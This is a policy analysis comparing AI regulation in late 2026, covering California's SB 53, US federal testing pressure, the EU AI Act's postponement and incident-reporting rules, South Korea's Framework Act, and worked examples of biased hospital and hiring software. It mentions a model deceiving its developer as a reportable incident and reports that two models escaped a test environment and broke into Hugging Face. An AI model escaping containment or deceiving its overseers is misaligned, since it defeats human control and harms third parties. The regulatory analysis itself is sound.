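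Accounts differ on what the frameworks must contain. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* lists independent assessments among the required contents, while Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) finds no requirement for independent audits. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, the law sets no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company must therefore describe its approach to outside assessment but doesn't have to commission one, which helps explain why the accounts differ.

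Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to the public. These incidents include injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Members of the public can report incidents too. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, according to Sidley's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*. These summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model in its own research for months before the public hears of it.

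The office usually handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. It receives reports on AI but has no power under SB 53 to inspect a developer or stop a release. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can ask a court for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company can face a penalty for failing to publish or report what the law requires, breaking its own framework, or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

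Whistleblower protection partly makes up for the lack of inspectors. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents may tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public, and developers may not punish them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response. The protection is fairly narrow. It covers a safety researcher who finds that managers have ignored a dangerous test result, but a salesperson who learns the same thing probably has to rely on California's general employment law.

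Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They describe a dilemma for governments, which may entrench poor rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later by letting companies design their own precautions, requiring them to publish their reasoning, and giving public bodies a way to verify it. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. So far, though, the law provides much more for trusting companies than for verifying their claims, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

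These duties would affect the hospital's software only if its vendor had trained a frontier model. Even then, they would concern catastrophes, not the order in which patients see a doctor.

### The American federal arrangement of 2026

No federal statute requires American companies to get permission before releasing an AI model. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order includes a disclaimer that it creates no licensing requirement.

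On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers could not use them again until 1 July. Export controls are normally used to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, and officials can apply them without showing that a product has harmed anyone. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

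An October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days will hesitate to decline a voluntary test or ignore a request to delay. If companies routinely wait for the government's agreement before releasing a model, the absence of a formal licence makes little difference to them.

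The administration can answer that the order should be read literally. Companies may decline the tests, the export controls rest on separate legislation, and one forced withdrawal and one limited release are little evidence of a system. The disclaimer also has some legal value, because a company that released a model without giving early access could cite it in court.

The arrangement differs from an ordinary licence, mostly to the disadvantage of companies and the public. A licensing law normally states who needs a licence, what the applicant must show, how long officials may take to decide and how to appeal. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials apply the same test to every company, or which risks would lead them to intervene. "De facto licensing"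 is a reasonable name for the pressure on frontier developers, but the arrangement lacks the rules and safeguards of a licensing system.

### A regulator that sees only paperwork

Suppose the ministry receives a file from the vendor of the ranking software with a risk plan, a description of the training data and a table showing 95% accuracy on past heart attacks. An official checks that every section is there and closes the case. This check counts as state supervision, since the definition used here includes registering systems. But it would not reveal the fault, because the file describes the patients in the records and the fault concerns people who are mostly missing from them.

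Incident reports can contain just as little detail. According to the statutory text published by CounselStack, the SB 53 reporting form requires the date of the event, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. This is sensible for a first alert within 24 hours, but it is too little information to establish the cause of an accident.

Companies can mislead even regulators that are much better funded than AI supervisors. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied heavily on Boeing's own engineers and documents when it certified the 737 MAX. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the agency about a flight-control system. As a result of the deception, the agency left the system out of a key report on pilot training. The system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. An AI supervisor with a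 dozen staff would be easier to mislead than the FAA, which had inspectors, test pilots and decades of experience.

Paperwork is still useful if officials can go beyond it, because a written claim gives investigators something definite to test, and a false claim may be an offence even where poor software is not. Officials should be able to see the records behind the summary and run the product on cases they choose. EU authorities can obtain training data and, if documents are not enough, test a system. South Korea's ministry can demand data once it suspects a breach, but an official who reads only the file may never suspect one. A few random checks each year, with no suspicion required, would make it riskier for companies to submit impressive files about products that nobody has examined.

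### A fine smaller than the cost of compliance

Suppose finding the missing patients and retraining the software would cost a South Korean vendor 200 million won. If the chance of the maximum fine of 30 million won is one in ten, the expected fine is 3 million won. Even if the fine were certain, a vendor that cared only about money would pay it rather than fix the fault, because doing so would save 170 million won.

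Small fines can even make behaviour worse. Gneezy and Rustichini, in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), studied ten day-care centres in Israel where some parents collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine, and the number of late parents there about doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The economists suggested that parents had begun to treat lateness as a service they could buy. Companies differ from parents in that most have lawyers who worry about any finding against them, but managers could also come to see a fixed penalty as a cost of doing business.

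A suspension order can make leaving the software unrepaired more costly than fixing it. If the software earns 150 million won a month and the minister suspends it for three months, the vendor loses 450 million won, more than twice the cost of the repair. In South Korea the order is therefore the real sanction, and the fine mainly helps enforce it. The fine is a weak deterrent, since a vendor that defied the order would again risk only 30 million won, although the minister could presumably issue a new order and fine it again. Hospitals might do more than the fine to enforce the order, because few would want to explain to a court why they kept using suspended software.

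The EU's percentage-based limits avoid most of this problem for large companies because they rise with turnover, while California's limit is the same for companies of any size. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the heavier duties can cover, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is far less. The attorney general can seek a penalty for each violation, and a public lawsuit over safety might drive away customers and staff, which could hurt a company more than the penalty. But neither possibility is certain enough to replace a power to halt the conduct, which SB 53 does not provide.

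### The cases for lighter and stronger supervision

South Korea's ministry defends its restraint as "minimum necessary regulation", but many in industry think the law still requires too much. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, criticises "blunt regulatory triggers" that could misdirect oversight and hold back innovation. In the report's Korean edition, 김 and a co-author add that computing thresholds, labels and high-impact designations produce more administrative work than real accountability. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the Korean government not to require outside certification and to clarify how investigations would work.

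Companies also object to penalties for breaking rules they cannot yet interpret. In December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend the grace period for fines. *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* (김, 2026) reports the federation's argument that fining companies before the detailed criteria are settled would increase their regulatory risk and inevitably cause confusion. Smaller firms and start-ups also said they were not ready.

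Supporters of stronger supervision focus first on the people a system might hurt. When South Korea's Framework Act took effect, four civil-society groups there said in a statement that it "turns a blind eye to citizens' safety and human rights". They had wanted EU-style bans on some uses, which the Act does not contain. The country's National Human Rights Commission had earlier objected to delaying enforcement.

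*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that standards, verification and transparency may all move too slowly for unexpected dangers. It argues that if officials learn a catastrophe is about to happen, they need experts who have planned for it and the legal authority to respond. The events of June 2026 partly support this. The government acted quickly, but it had to use a power designed for another purpose, with no published criteria for applying it to a model.

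The two sides disagree less about paperwork than they seem to. ITIF considers much of it wasted effort, and ARI doubts that disclosure alone can protect the public. A law could require fewer routine reports and give officials clearer powers to test a product and stop it in an emergency. This would not end the dispute, because start-ups fear the investigation itself. A company with twelve employees may lose a month's work answering questions about software that turns out to be sound. Legislators can address that fear by limiting how long an investigation may last and what officials may demand, and by giving the company a quick appeal. Patients have no comparable protection if officials cannot investigate.

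## What is in force and what is only proposed

In early December 2026, no jurisdiction had all three layers in force. Only the EU expressly required adversarial testing, and only of the most advanced models. Only China required ethics committees. State supervision was much more common, but South Korea had suspended most investigations and fines, and in the EU and New York some of the main duties had not yet taken effect.

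### The position in early December 2026

In the table, "voluntary" covers official guidance, state tests that need a company's consent, and laws that leave the choice to the company. "Enacted for later" means a law exists but its duties start on a future date. "Absent" means the main AI rules don't cover the subject, though a company may still do the work. The table leaves out rules that bind only government bodies, as well as general laws on products, privacy and discrimination.

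| Jurisdiction | Red-teaming | Ethics committee | State supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Voluntary | Voluntary | In force but not enforced |
| China | Absent | In force | In force |
| EU, most advanced models | In force | Absent | In force |
| EU, high-risk uses | Absent | Absent | Enacted for later |
| Vietnam | Absent | Absent | In force |
| US, federal level | Voluntary | Absent | Voluntary |
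| California | Voluntary | Absent | In force |
| New York | Voluntary | Absent | Enacted for later |
| UK | Voluntary | Absent | Proposed |
| Japan | Voluntary | Absent | In force |
| Brazil | Absent | Absent | Proposed |

The red-teaming column excludes South Korea's duty to assess the risks of the largest models, China's question banks for chatbots and the general testing that the EU will require of high-risk systems, because a company can meet each of these requirements without attacking a system. The committee column excludes general advice on governing AI internally, such as Japan's business guidelines and the NIST framework in the United States, although some companies may follow that advice by setting up a committee.

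### The EU's postponement

The AI Act's duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 8 July 2026, the European Union adopted the Omnibus regulation, which postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

The regulation's preamble explains the delay. The technical standards that would show providers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise providers. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs too much. The Commission must now publish guidance on combining the Act with product law by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring products after sale by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties start.

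The Korean law firm Hwawoo, quoted by 이 and 남, warned companies that the EU had postponed the deadline but not the requirements. This is mostly right, but the Omnibus also relaxed some rules. It lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality-management system previously open only to the smallest, and puts AI in machinery under that sector's own law.

An exemption for existing products could matter more to patients than the new dates. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design then changes significantly. According to the preamble, a vendor that has lawfully sold one copy before the duties start may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, provided the design stays the same. For example, the vendor of the ranking software could sell one copy in November 2027 and thirty-nine more in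 2028, all exempt from the new requirements.

This gives the vendor a reason not to fix the fault. Retraining the software on better records might count as a significant change, and the vendor would then have to meet all the high-risk requirements, including conformity assessment. The vendor could sell the faulty version without meeting any of them, although medical-device and liability law would still apply. The exemption is narrower for systems intended for use by public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the system has not changed. Public hospitals might benefit from this deadline, but private ones would not.

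A developer may need data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects strictly, to find out whether software treats an ethnic minority worse. A provision of the Omnibus that already applies lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and they take the required precautions. The vendor may therefore look for the missing patients now, although the AI Act does not yet require it to.

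The Commission's powers to supervise providers of general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2026. From the same date, companies had to label deepfakes and tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. For the year before that, the EU's red-teaming duty was in force but not enforced, much like South Korea's law today.

### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's grace period for investigations and fines lasts until January 2027, and many companies want more time. 김 reports that only 2% of the 101 start-ups in a survey presented at the National Assembly in January had drawn up a plan and were preparing to comply. On 9 December, the Electronic Times reported no decision on an extension. It said that an extension had not been on the agenda of the ministry's study group on reforming the Act, but that the government would need to consider one.

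In September, 김 reported in Seoul Shinmun that the government was also revising its guidelines on which AI counts as high-impact and what its operators must do. It aimed to finish in January and publish them by the end of June 2027 at the latest. If the grace period ends on schedule and the guidelines slip to June, companies could face fines for about five months while the ministry is still revising them. One developer told the Korea Enterprises Federation that companies might build systems to fit the provisional criteria and then have to rebuild them.

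This is a good argument for delaying fines that depend on unclear criteria. It is a much weaker argument for delaying the fine for disobeying a corrective order, because a company that has received an order knows what the ministry wants. The government could extend the grace period for the first kind of fine and end it for the second.

The grace period does not cover exceptional cases such as deaths. If a patient died after the ranking software placed them too low, officials could therefore already investigate, provided they treated the software as high-impact.

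### Labels that understate or overstate the law

China's ethics-review measures have "trial" in their title. In Chinese rule-making, this signals that the departments expect to revise the text after some experience with it, but compliance is compulsory. The measures on generative AI are also binding, and "interim" in their title has a similar meaning.

China has separate binding rules for different uses of AI, so anyone looking for a single AI law may also underestimate how much is in force. Prabhakar and colleagues list rules on recommendation algorithms (in effect since March 2022), synthetic media (since January 2023) and labels for AI-generated content (since September 2025).

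Vietnam's entry overstates how far its AI law applies today. The law took effect on 1 March 2026, but systems already operating by then have until 1 March 2027 to comply, and those in health care, education and finance have until 1 September 2027. A hospital already using ranking software in February 2026 therefore has much longer to comply than one that introduced a new product in April.

Japan's AI Promotion Act has been fully in force since 1 September 2025, but its supervision is light. The government can request information, issue guidance and publicise misuse that harms people's rights. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the Act sets no fines for private companies. Bad publicity may be enough to change how a large company with a reputation to protect behaves, but it is less of a threat to a small vendor that few patients have heard of.

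California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, lets large frontier developers decide what red-teaming and other testing to promise in their safety frameworks, but the state can seek a penalty if they break those promises. A developer that promises little is therefore less likely to be penalized than one that promises a lot and falls short. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will take a similar approach from 1 January 2027.

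The American federal entries need the most caution. Testing is legally voluntary, but since the forced withdrawal of two models in June 2026, that status has been a poor guide to what the government may do.

### The UK: a regulator and an AI Bill

The UK has no general AI statute, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee wants the government to ban the most dangerous uses, regulate others according to risk and impose strong sanctions on organisations whose AI damages human rights. The report also considers due diligence duties and prior approval for high-risk activities.

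The committee held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. It heard about software that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and about software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Existing laws and regulators cover some of these harms, but no single body coordinates the regulation of AI. The committee concluded that some people would be harmed and unable to get redress.

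The committee found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less power and fewer resources to spot the risks. This weakens Park's argument about South Korea that a hospital can protect itself by contract. A large hospital group might negotiate good terms, but a small hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor offers. The committee wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent the harm, which would usually mean the vendor if the fault is in the training data.

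A select committee can recommend a bill, but the government decides whether to introduce one. The committee describes the government's approach as focused on growth, although it credits ministers with reducing some risks, especially to national security. The UK entry should therefore stay at "proposed" until a bill becomes law.

### Brazil: rights for affected persons

Brazil's Bill 2338 is further along than the British proposal. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. If the Chamber amends the text, the Senate has to consider the changes.

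The Senate's version follows the EU in sorting AI by risk and prohibiting some uses. Organisations would have to assess the effects of high-risk systems, and the data-protection authority would coordinate the sector regulators. Fines could reach 50 million reais (roughly 9 million US dollars) or 2% of turnover per violation.

The bill's main benefit for the patient is that it would give people affected by high-risk systems the right to ask for an explanation, contest the decision and request a human review. But a patient could use these rights only after learning that software had influenced their wait. The bill would add supervision and some testing, but it would not make ethics committees compulsory.

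### The United States: bills in opposite directions

Prabhakar and colleagues, whose survey runs to 15 August 2026, found no comprehensive federal AI statute. Members of Congress have proposed very different ways to fill the gap.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the proposal that would add the most to the rules already in force. It would create a testing programme for advanced AI at the Department of Energy, including adversarial tests by red teams, and bar developers that don't take part from releasing such systems. Developers that broke this rule would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill would give the United States compulsory red-teaming and state supervision of frontier models, but it would do little to oversee hospital software that needs only modest computing power.

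Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, from the same month, would loosen control. Companies could apply to have federal rules waived or modified for two years at a time while they tested AI products, but would have to explain how they would manage the risks. Supporters see this as a way to learn which rules are out of date. However, a waiver could remove a protection before anyone knows whether the product needs it.

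Some proposals would also override state AI laws, and could undo the California and New York laws without putting anything comparable in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but the idea has returned since. Any bill that has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

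### South Korea: clearer terms, few new duties

South Korea's legislators have proposed far more AI bills than they are likely to pass. 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that members of the current National Assembly introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years.

Nine bills from the summer of 2026 would amend the Framework Act itself. Besides the one on AI that manages workers, 안 describes several that would strengthen supervision:

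- The state could designate and manage AI models that might seriously endanger national security or public safety.
- Companies would have to set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do, and manage the risks of connecting them to outside systems.
- Public bodies would have to carry out a security review before using AI, control access to it and prevent leaks of public data.

The third of these comes closest to a review layer, and a public hospital might fall under it. But a security review would check whether patient records could leak, and would probably miss a ranking that places some patients too low. None of the nine bills, as 안 describes them, would require red-teaming or ethics committees.

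The government prefers smaller changes. On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee decided that ministries should amend existing laws before writing new ones and clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them. It made an exception for cases where AI misuse creates a real danger to life, physical safety or fundamental rights and existing law cannot deal with that danger.

The ministry's study group reached a similar view after about eight months of work, which included reviewing more than 1,000 enquiries to the Act's help desk. According to the Electronic Times, its draft would clarify who counts as a developer, a business that uses AI in its services, or a user. It would keep regulation to a minimum and leave AI agents to existing law for now. The group's reasons included strong global competition and the lack of notable problems so far.

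The second reason is weak as evidence because few problems would come to light even if there were many. The ministry has suspended most of its investigations, and many people don't know when AI has affected them. The group's view may still be right, but it would be more convincing if officials had spent a year looking for problems.

Clarifying the Act's terms could have a larger effect than it appears to. In October the Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 changes to the Act. According to the newspaper Busan Ilbo, the federation complained that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as services for customers. The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook wrote in August that a company does not become an AI business operator merely because its staff use AI for internal work, such as summarising documents. A clarification along those lines would be harmless, but an exemption for all in-house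 AI would also cover a bank that assesses loan applicants with its own software and a hospital that writes its own ranking tool.

The amendments already in force mainly promote AI. Since 21 July 2026, public bodies have had to give priority consideration to AI products and services, and the state has had to support people at a disadvantage in using AI, as 김 reported for the news site Edaily.

### A scale for comparing national rules

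Prabhakar and colleagues' August 2026 framework allows a more detailed comparison than six labels can. An evaluator fixes a cut-off date, lists a country's official AI documents and scores them from 1 to 5 on many points, citing the provision that supports each score. If the evaluator cannot establish whether a provision exists, the point counts as "not scorable", so a country does not lose marks for having documents that are hard to find.

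The scales for audits and red-teaming run as follows:

| Score | Independent audits | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 2 | Encouraged but not required | Encouraged but not defined |
| 3 | Required for some high-risk uses | Mentioned, with some guidelines |
| 4 | Required for most high-risk uses | Requirements clearly defined |
| 5 | Required for all high-risk uses and strongly encouraged for others | Comprehensive requirements, with specific methods and scenarios |

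The audit scale rises as more systems face a compulsory check, whereas the red-teaming scale rises mainly with how detailed the instructions are. A voluntary guide with thorough test scenarios could therefore score higher on red-teaming than a binding law that requires adversarial testing in a single clause. South Korea's Framework Act, scored alone, would probably get a 1 for red-teaming because it never mentions the practice.

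The separate score for legal force has little effect on a country's overall result. Each of the five categories counts for 20% of the total, divided equally among its criteria and then among their parts. Red-teaming is one of four parts of a criterion, and its category has five criteria, so it counts for 1% (20% × 1/5 × 1/4). Moving from the lowest red-teaming score to the highest would raise the overall result by 0.04 points. Legal force counts for even less than red-teaming, so evaluators should look at the separate scores before the total, as Prabhakar and colleagues also advise.

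The paper by Prabhakar and colleagues contains no full country scores. Its only worked example concerns legal force, where the EU's AI Act and South Korea's Framework Act would each receive a 5 and Singapore's non-binding guidance a 2. The researchers stress that several evaluators still need to test the method on complete sets of documents, and that these scores do not measure enforcement. South Korea would therefore keep its 5 even if the government extended the grace period for another year.

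## Who must find a harm and who must correct it

A law can rate highest for legal force and still leave it unclear who must find, report and stop the harm an AI system causes, and who must compensate the victim. The EU's AI Act divides the first three tasks mainly between the company that builds a high-risk system and the company that uses it. South Korea's Framework Act, as the ministry reads it, places duties on the builder and the reseller but none on the company that uses the system to make decisions about people. Neither law gives the victim a right to compensation.

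### Four tasks, three layers

Testers, committees and authorities each cover some of the four tasks:

| Task | Testers | Ethics committee | State authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Compulsory only for the most advanced models in the EU | Compulsory in China for sensitive research, mostly from plans | Through inspections, complaints and reports |
| Report | To the company, which may have to tell the regulator | To the project's head, and yearly to the state in China | To other authorities, in the EU |
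| Stop | No power | In China, by refusing or suspending a project | In most jurisdictions |
| Compensate | No role | No role | Little or none, so the victim usually has to sue |

None of the three layers monitors a system daily. A red team has usually finished its work before customers start using the product, a committee's follow-up may end at delivery, and inspectors tend to arrive after a complaint. The laws therefore depend on companies to notice most harms, so it matters a great deal which company must look for them.

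### A rejected job applicant

Park compares the two laws through a hiring example. Company A develops a hiring system, company B resells it unchanged, company C uses it to choose staff, and D applies to C for a job and is rejected. To trace a harm through this example, suppose A trained the system on ten years of decisions by managers who disliked career gaps. The system scores every application and rejects the lowest-scoring ones without a recruiter seeing them. D spent two years at home with a small child and receives a rejection four minutes after applying. More women than men take such breaks, so the system also rejects more women.

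In the EU, A is the provider, B the distributor and C the deployer, and the duties of A and C protect D. Before selling the system, A must assess its risks to fundamental rights, examine the training data for bias and design the system so that people can oversee it. B has lighter duties, such as checking for the CE mark and not selling a system that breaks the rules. C must follow A's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell D that the system played a part in the decision. D can then ask C to explain that part. These duties start on 2 December 2027.

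Under the South Korean ministry's reading, A and B are both AI business operators, and they owe their duties to C, the "user". One odd result is that the operators must tell C that the product contains AI, which C presumably knew when it bought AI hiring software. The ministry's guideline also says operators should make efforts to compensate users after an incident. This covers C if bad scores cost it money, although C could already rely on its contract, but it does not cover D. According to Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, a news report on the draft decree, C would not even have to explain its use of AI to D.

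The guideline suggests collecting the opinions of affected persons every three or six months. But A has never met D and has no list of the people C turned down.

D's main protection in the Framework Act is the impact assessment in Article 35, which operators need only "endeavor" to make. It should cover effects on fundamental rights and take account of vulnerable groups. Public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed, which gives companies a commercial reason to do the assessment if they hope to sell to the government. Those that sell only to private employers have much less reason, since they face no order or fine for skipping it.

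The assessment also falls to companies that know too little. A and B cannot tell which jobs C will advertise or who will apply, so, as Park puts it, they have to imagine the uses and carry out imaginary assessments. The EU gives the corresponding task to deployers, who know these things, but Article 27 leaves out most private employers. If C were a city council, it would have to assess the system's effects on applicants and send the results to the authority. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is drafting a compulsory template for this. If C is an ordinary private company, nobody in the EU has to assess how this use affects these applicants, although A must still consider fundamental rights in general.

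South Korea will make a similar distinction between public and private deployers. From 28 February 2027, a separate law on AI in public administration will require public bodies that use AI to assess its impact.

All of this assumes that the system rejects D by itself. The ministry's guideline counts only fully automated hiring as high-impact, so if a recruiter at C glanced at the score and pressed "confirm", A and B would probably no longer have high-impact duties. The system would still be high-risk in the EU.

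A sensible law would give duties to both A and C, as the EU's does. The ministry's approach has some merit, because A can repair the system once for all its customers, while a company with twelve employees can hardly inspect the training data of software it rents by the month. But C decides whether to use the system, how strictly to set it and whether anyone reviews the rejections. South Korea's Presidential Council on National AI Strategy, of which Park is a member, has told the ministry to prepare amendments that would protect "affected persons" instead of "users" and divide the duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. Even before the Act is amended, a court might hold that C has duties under it. The guideline does not bind judges, and Park argues that the Act's definition of a business that offers services "by use of" another company's AI fits C better than it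 fits A or B.

### Following the bias to its correction

Suppose C receives 1,000 applications in a year, 100 of them from people with a career break. The system passes 5 of those 100 (5%) and 270 of the other 900 (30%). D cannot tell from a single rejection whether it was fair, and A does not see the results unless C shares them. Only C holds both figures, and on 1 March 2028 one of its analysts happens to compare them.

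In the EU, the finding should set off the following steps:

1. C suspends the system and informs A or B, and the authority, because it has reason to think that the system endangers fundamental rights.
2. If the scores have led to a breach of EU equality law, the case is a "serious incident". C must tell A immediately, and A must report it to the authority within 15 days, by 16 March if the period starts with the analyst's discovery.
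3. A investigates the cause. Until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later inquiry.
4. A corrects the system, withdraws it, disables it or recalls it, and warns B and the other customers.
5. The authority informs the national bodies that protect fundamental rights and takes any measures it considers necessary, within seven days of A's report.

The later steps depend on C finding the harm. C has to monitor the system on the basis of A's instructions, and if these don't mention career breaks, C's staff may not think to compare the two groups. C also has a reason not to look, because the comparison could show that it has broken the law itself. Even after the discovery, A might deny that there has been an incident. Preferring people with unbroken careers can be lawful if the employer can justify it, so A could argue that there is no breach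 until a court finds one. That argument would make the 15-day limit almost meaningless in discrimination cases.

In South Korea, the analyst's discovery triggers no duty under the Framework Act. C may complain to B as a dissatisfied customer, but it doesn't have to. Under the guideline, developers should monitor their systems in real time, but Park objects that they usually have no practical means of intervening once another company is using the product. Article 34 does not require A or B to report incidents to the ministry. If D or a journalist alerted the ministry, it could investigate and issue a corrective order. It could do so even during the grace period if it considered the case a human rights violation. As the ministry reads the Act, the order would go to A or B. C could presumably keep using the old version as long as the software still ran.

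Repairing the system also leaves D without a job. Neither AI law requires C to reconsider the 95 people with career breaks whom it rejected, some of whom it might have turned down anyway. Older privacy laws give them more recourse, but they have to request it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally lets people demand human review of a fully automated decision with serious effects. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so D might still have this right even if a recruiter quickly approved the rejection. South Korea's privacy law lets people ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions and, in some cases, refuse them.

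### Incident reports in the EU

Two articles of the AI Act connect the companies that use high-risk systems with the supervisory authorities. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale by collecting and analysing performance data, some of which may come from deployers. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to these authorities. An incident is serious if a system directly or indirectly causes death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Both articles will have practical effect once the high-risk rules apply.

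Providers of the most advanced models already have a duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, under Article 55. That article says only "without undue delay", but the European Commission's Code of Practice adds deadlines for the companies that signed it. They run from the moment a company becomes aware of the incident or, under the Code, of its model's involvement:

| What happened | High-risk systems, Article 73 | Most advanced models, Code of Practice |
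|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

The first report may be incomplete. Signatories of the Code then update it at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include the chain of events, the root cause and any safeguards that failed. This is far more than the short statement that California's SB 53 requires, and could help an authority prevent similar incidents. The Code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies less afraid to file one.

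An incident in July 2026 tested these rules. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones. One gap is that the definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. If a company catches an escaping model at the last moment, that counts as a near miss, and the Code asks for data on near misses only as background to the report on a serious incident.

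The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped to steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. The duty to report was in force at the time, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August. The Commission sent its first formal questions to model providers on 24 August, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, according to Uuk, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

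National authorities are less ready. Yicai adds that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact. A provider in A's position needs to know where to send its report.

### Whether findings and refusals reach the regulator

A red team's discovery is not an incident, because nobody has suffered harm yet, but for the most advanced models it should still reach the AI Office. Signatories of the Code report to the Office on each model before release and include any available reports from outside evaluators. They must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations, with the results, for at least ten years and provide it on request.

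Companies still have a lot of freedom in what they report. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from a research centre on AI governance, finds that providers largely decide for themselves how to document biological risks and communicate them to the Office, and that outsiders can see little of how they escalate worrying results. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that safety also depends on choices such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels providers to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

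For signatories this is slightly too strong, because the Code requires them to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and to show them to the Office if it asks. But the Code does not define a key decision, so a company could sincerely regard the end of testing as scheduling and not record it. An official also has to know that a choice existed before asking about it.

For a high-risk product such as A's hiring system, the duty to report a fault depends partly on when it is found. If testers discover the career-break problem in the month before launch, A must deal with it, but the test report stays in A's technical file unless an authority demands it. If they discover it a month after launch and it endangers people's rights, A must inform the authority at once. The distinction is reasonable, since a fault in an unsold product harms nobody. However, regulators see few of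 the faults that companies find and repair early, and knowing about them would help regulators judge other companies' products.

South Korea makes operators of the largest systems submit their risk management results to the ministry, but operators of high-impact systems need only keep documents. In China, chatbot providers file their test results with the cyberspace authorities.

An ethics committee's refusal is even less likely to reach a regulator. None of the laws compared here clearly requires a committee to report each refusal when it makes it. China comes closest, because committees must report on their work every year by 31 March, but a refusal from April could take almost a year to appear in a report, if it appears at all. China's state-selected second panel reviews only projects that the first committee approved. In South Korea, a company could ignore its committee's refusal and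 launch the product without telling anyone outside the company.

A regulator would most likely learn from an employee that a refusal had been overridden. The EU's AI Office has a confidential channel for people who work with model providers and a complaints tool that anyone can use to report suspected breaches in its area.

### Who is responsible inside a company

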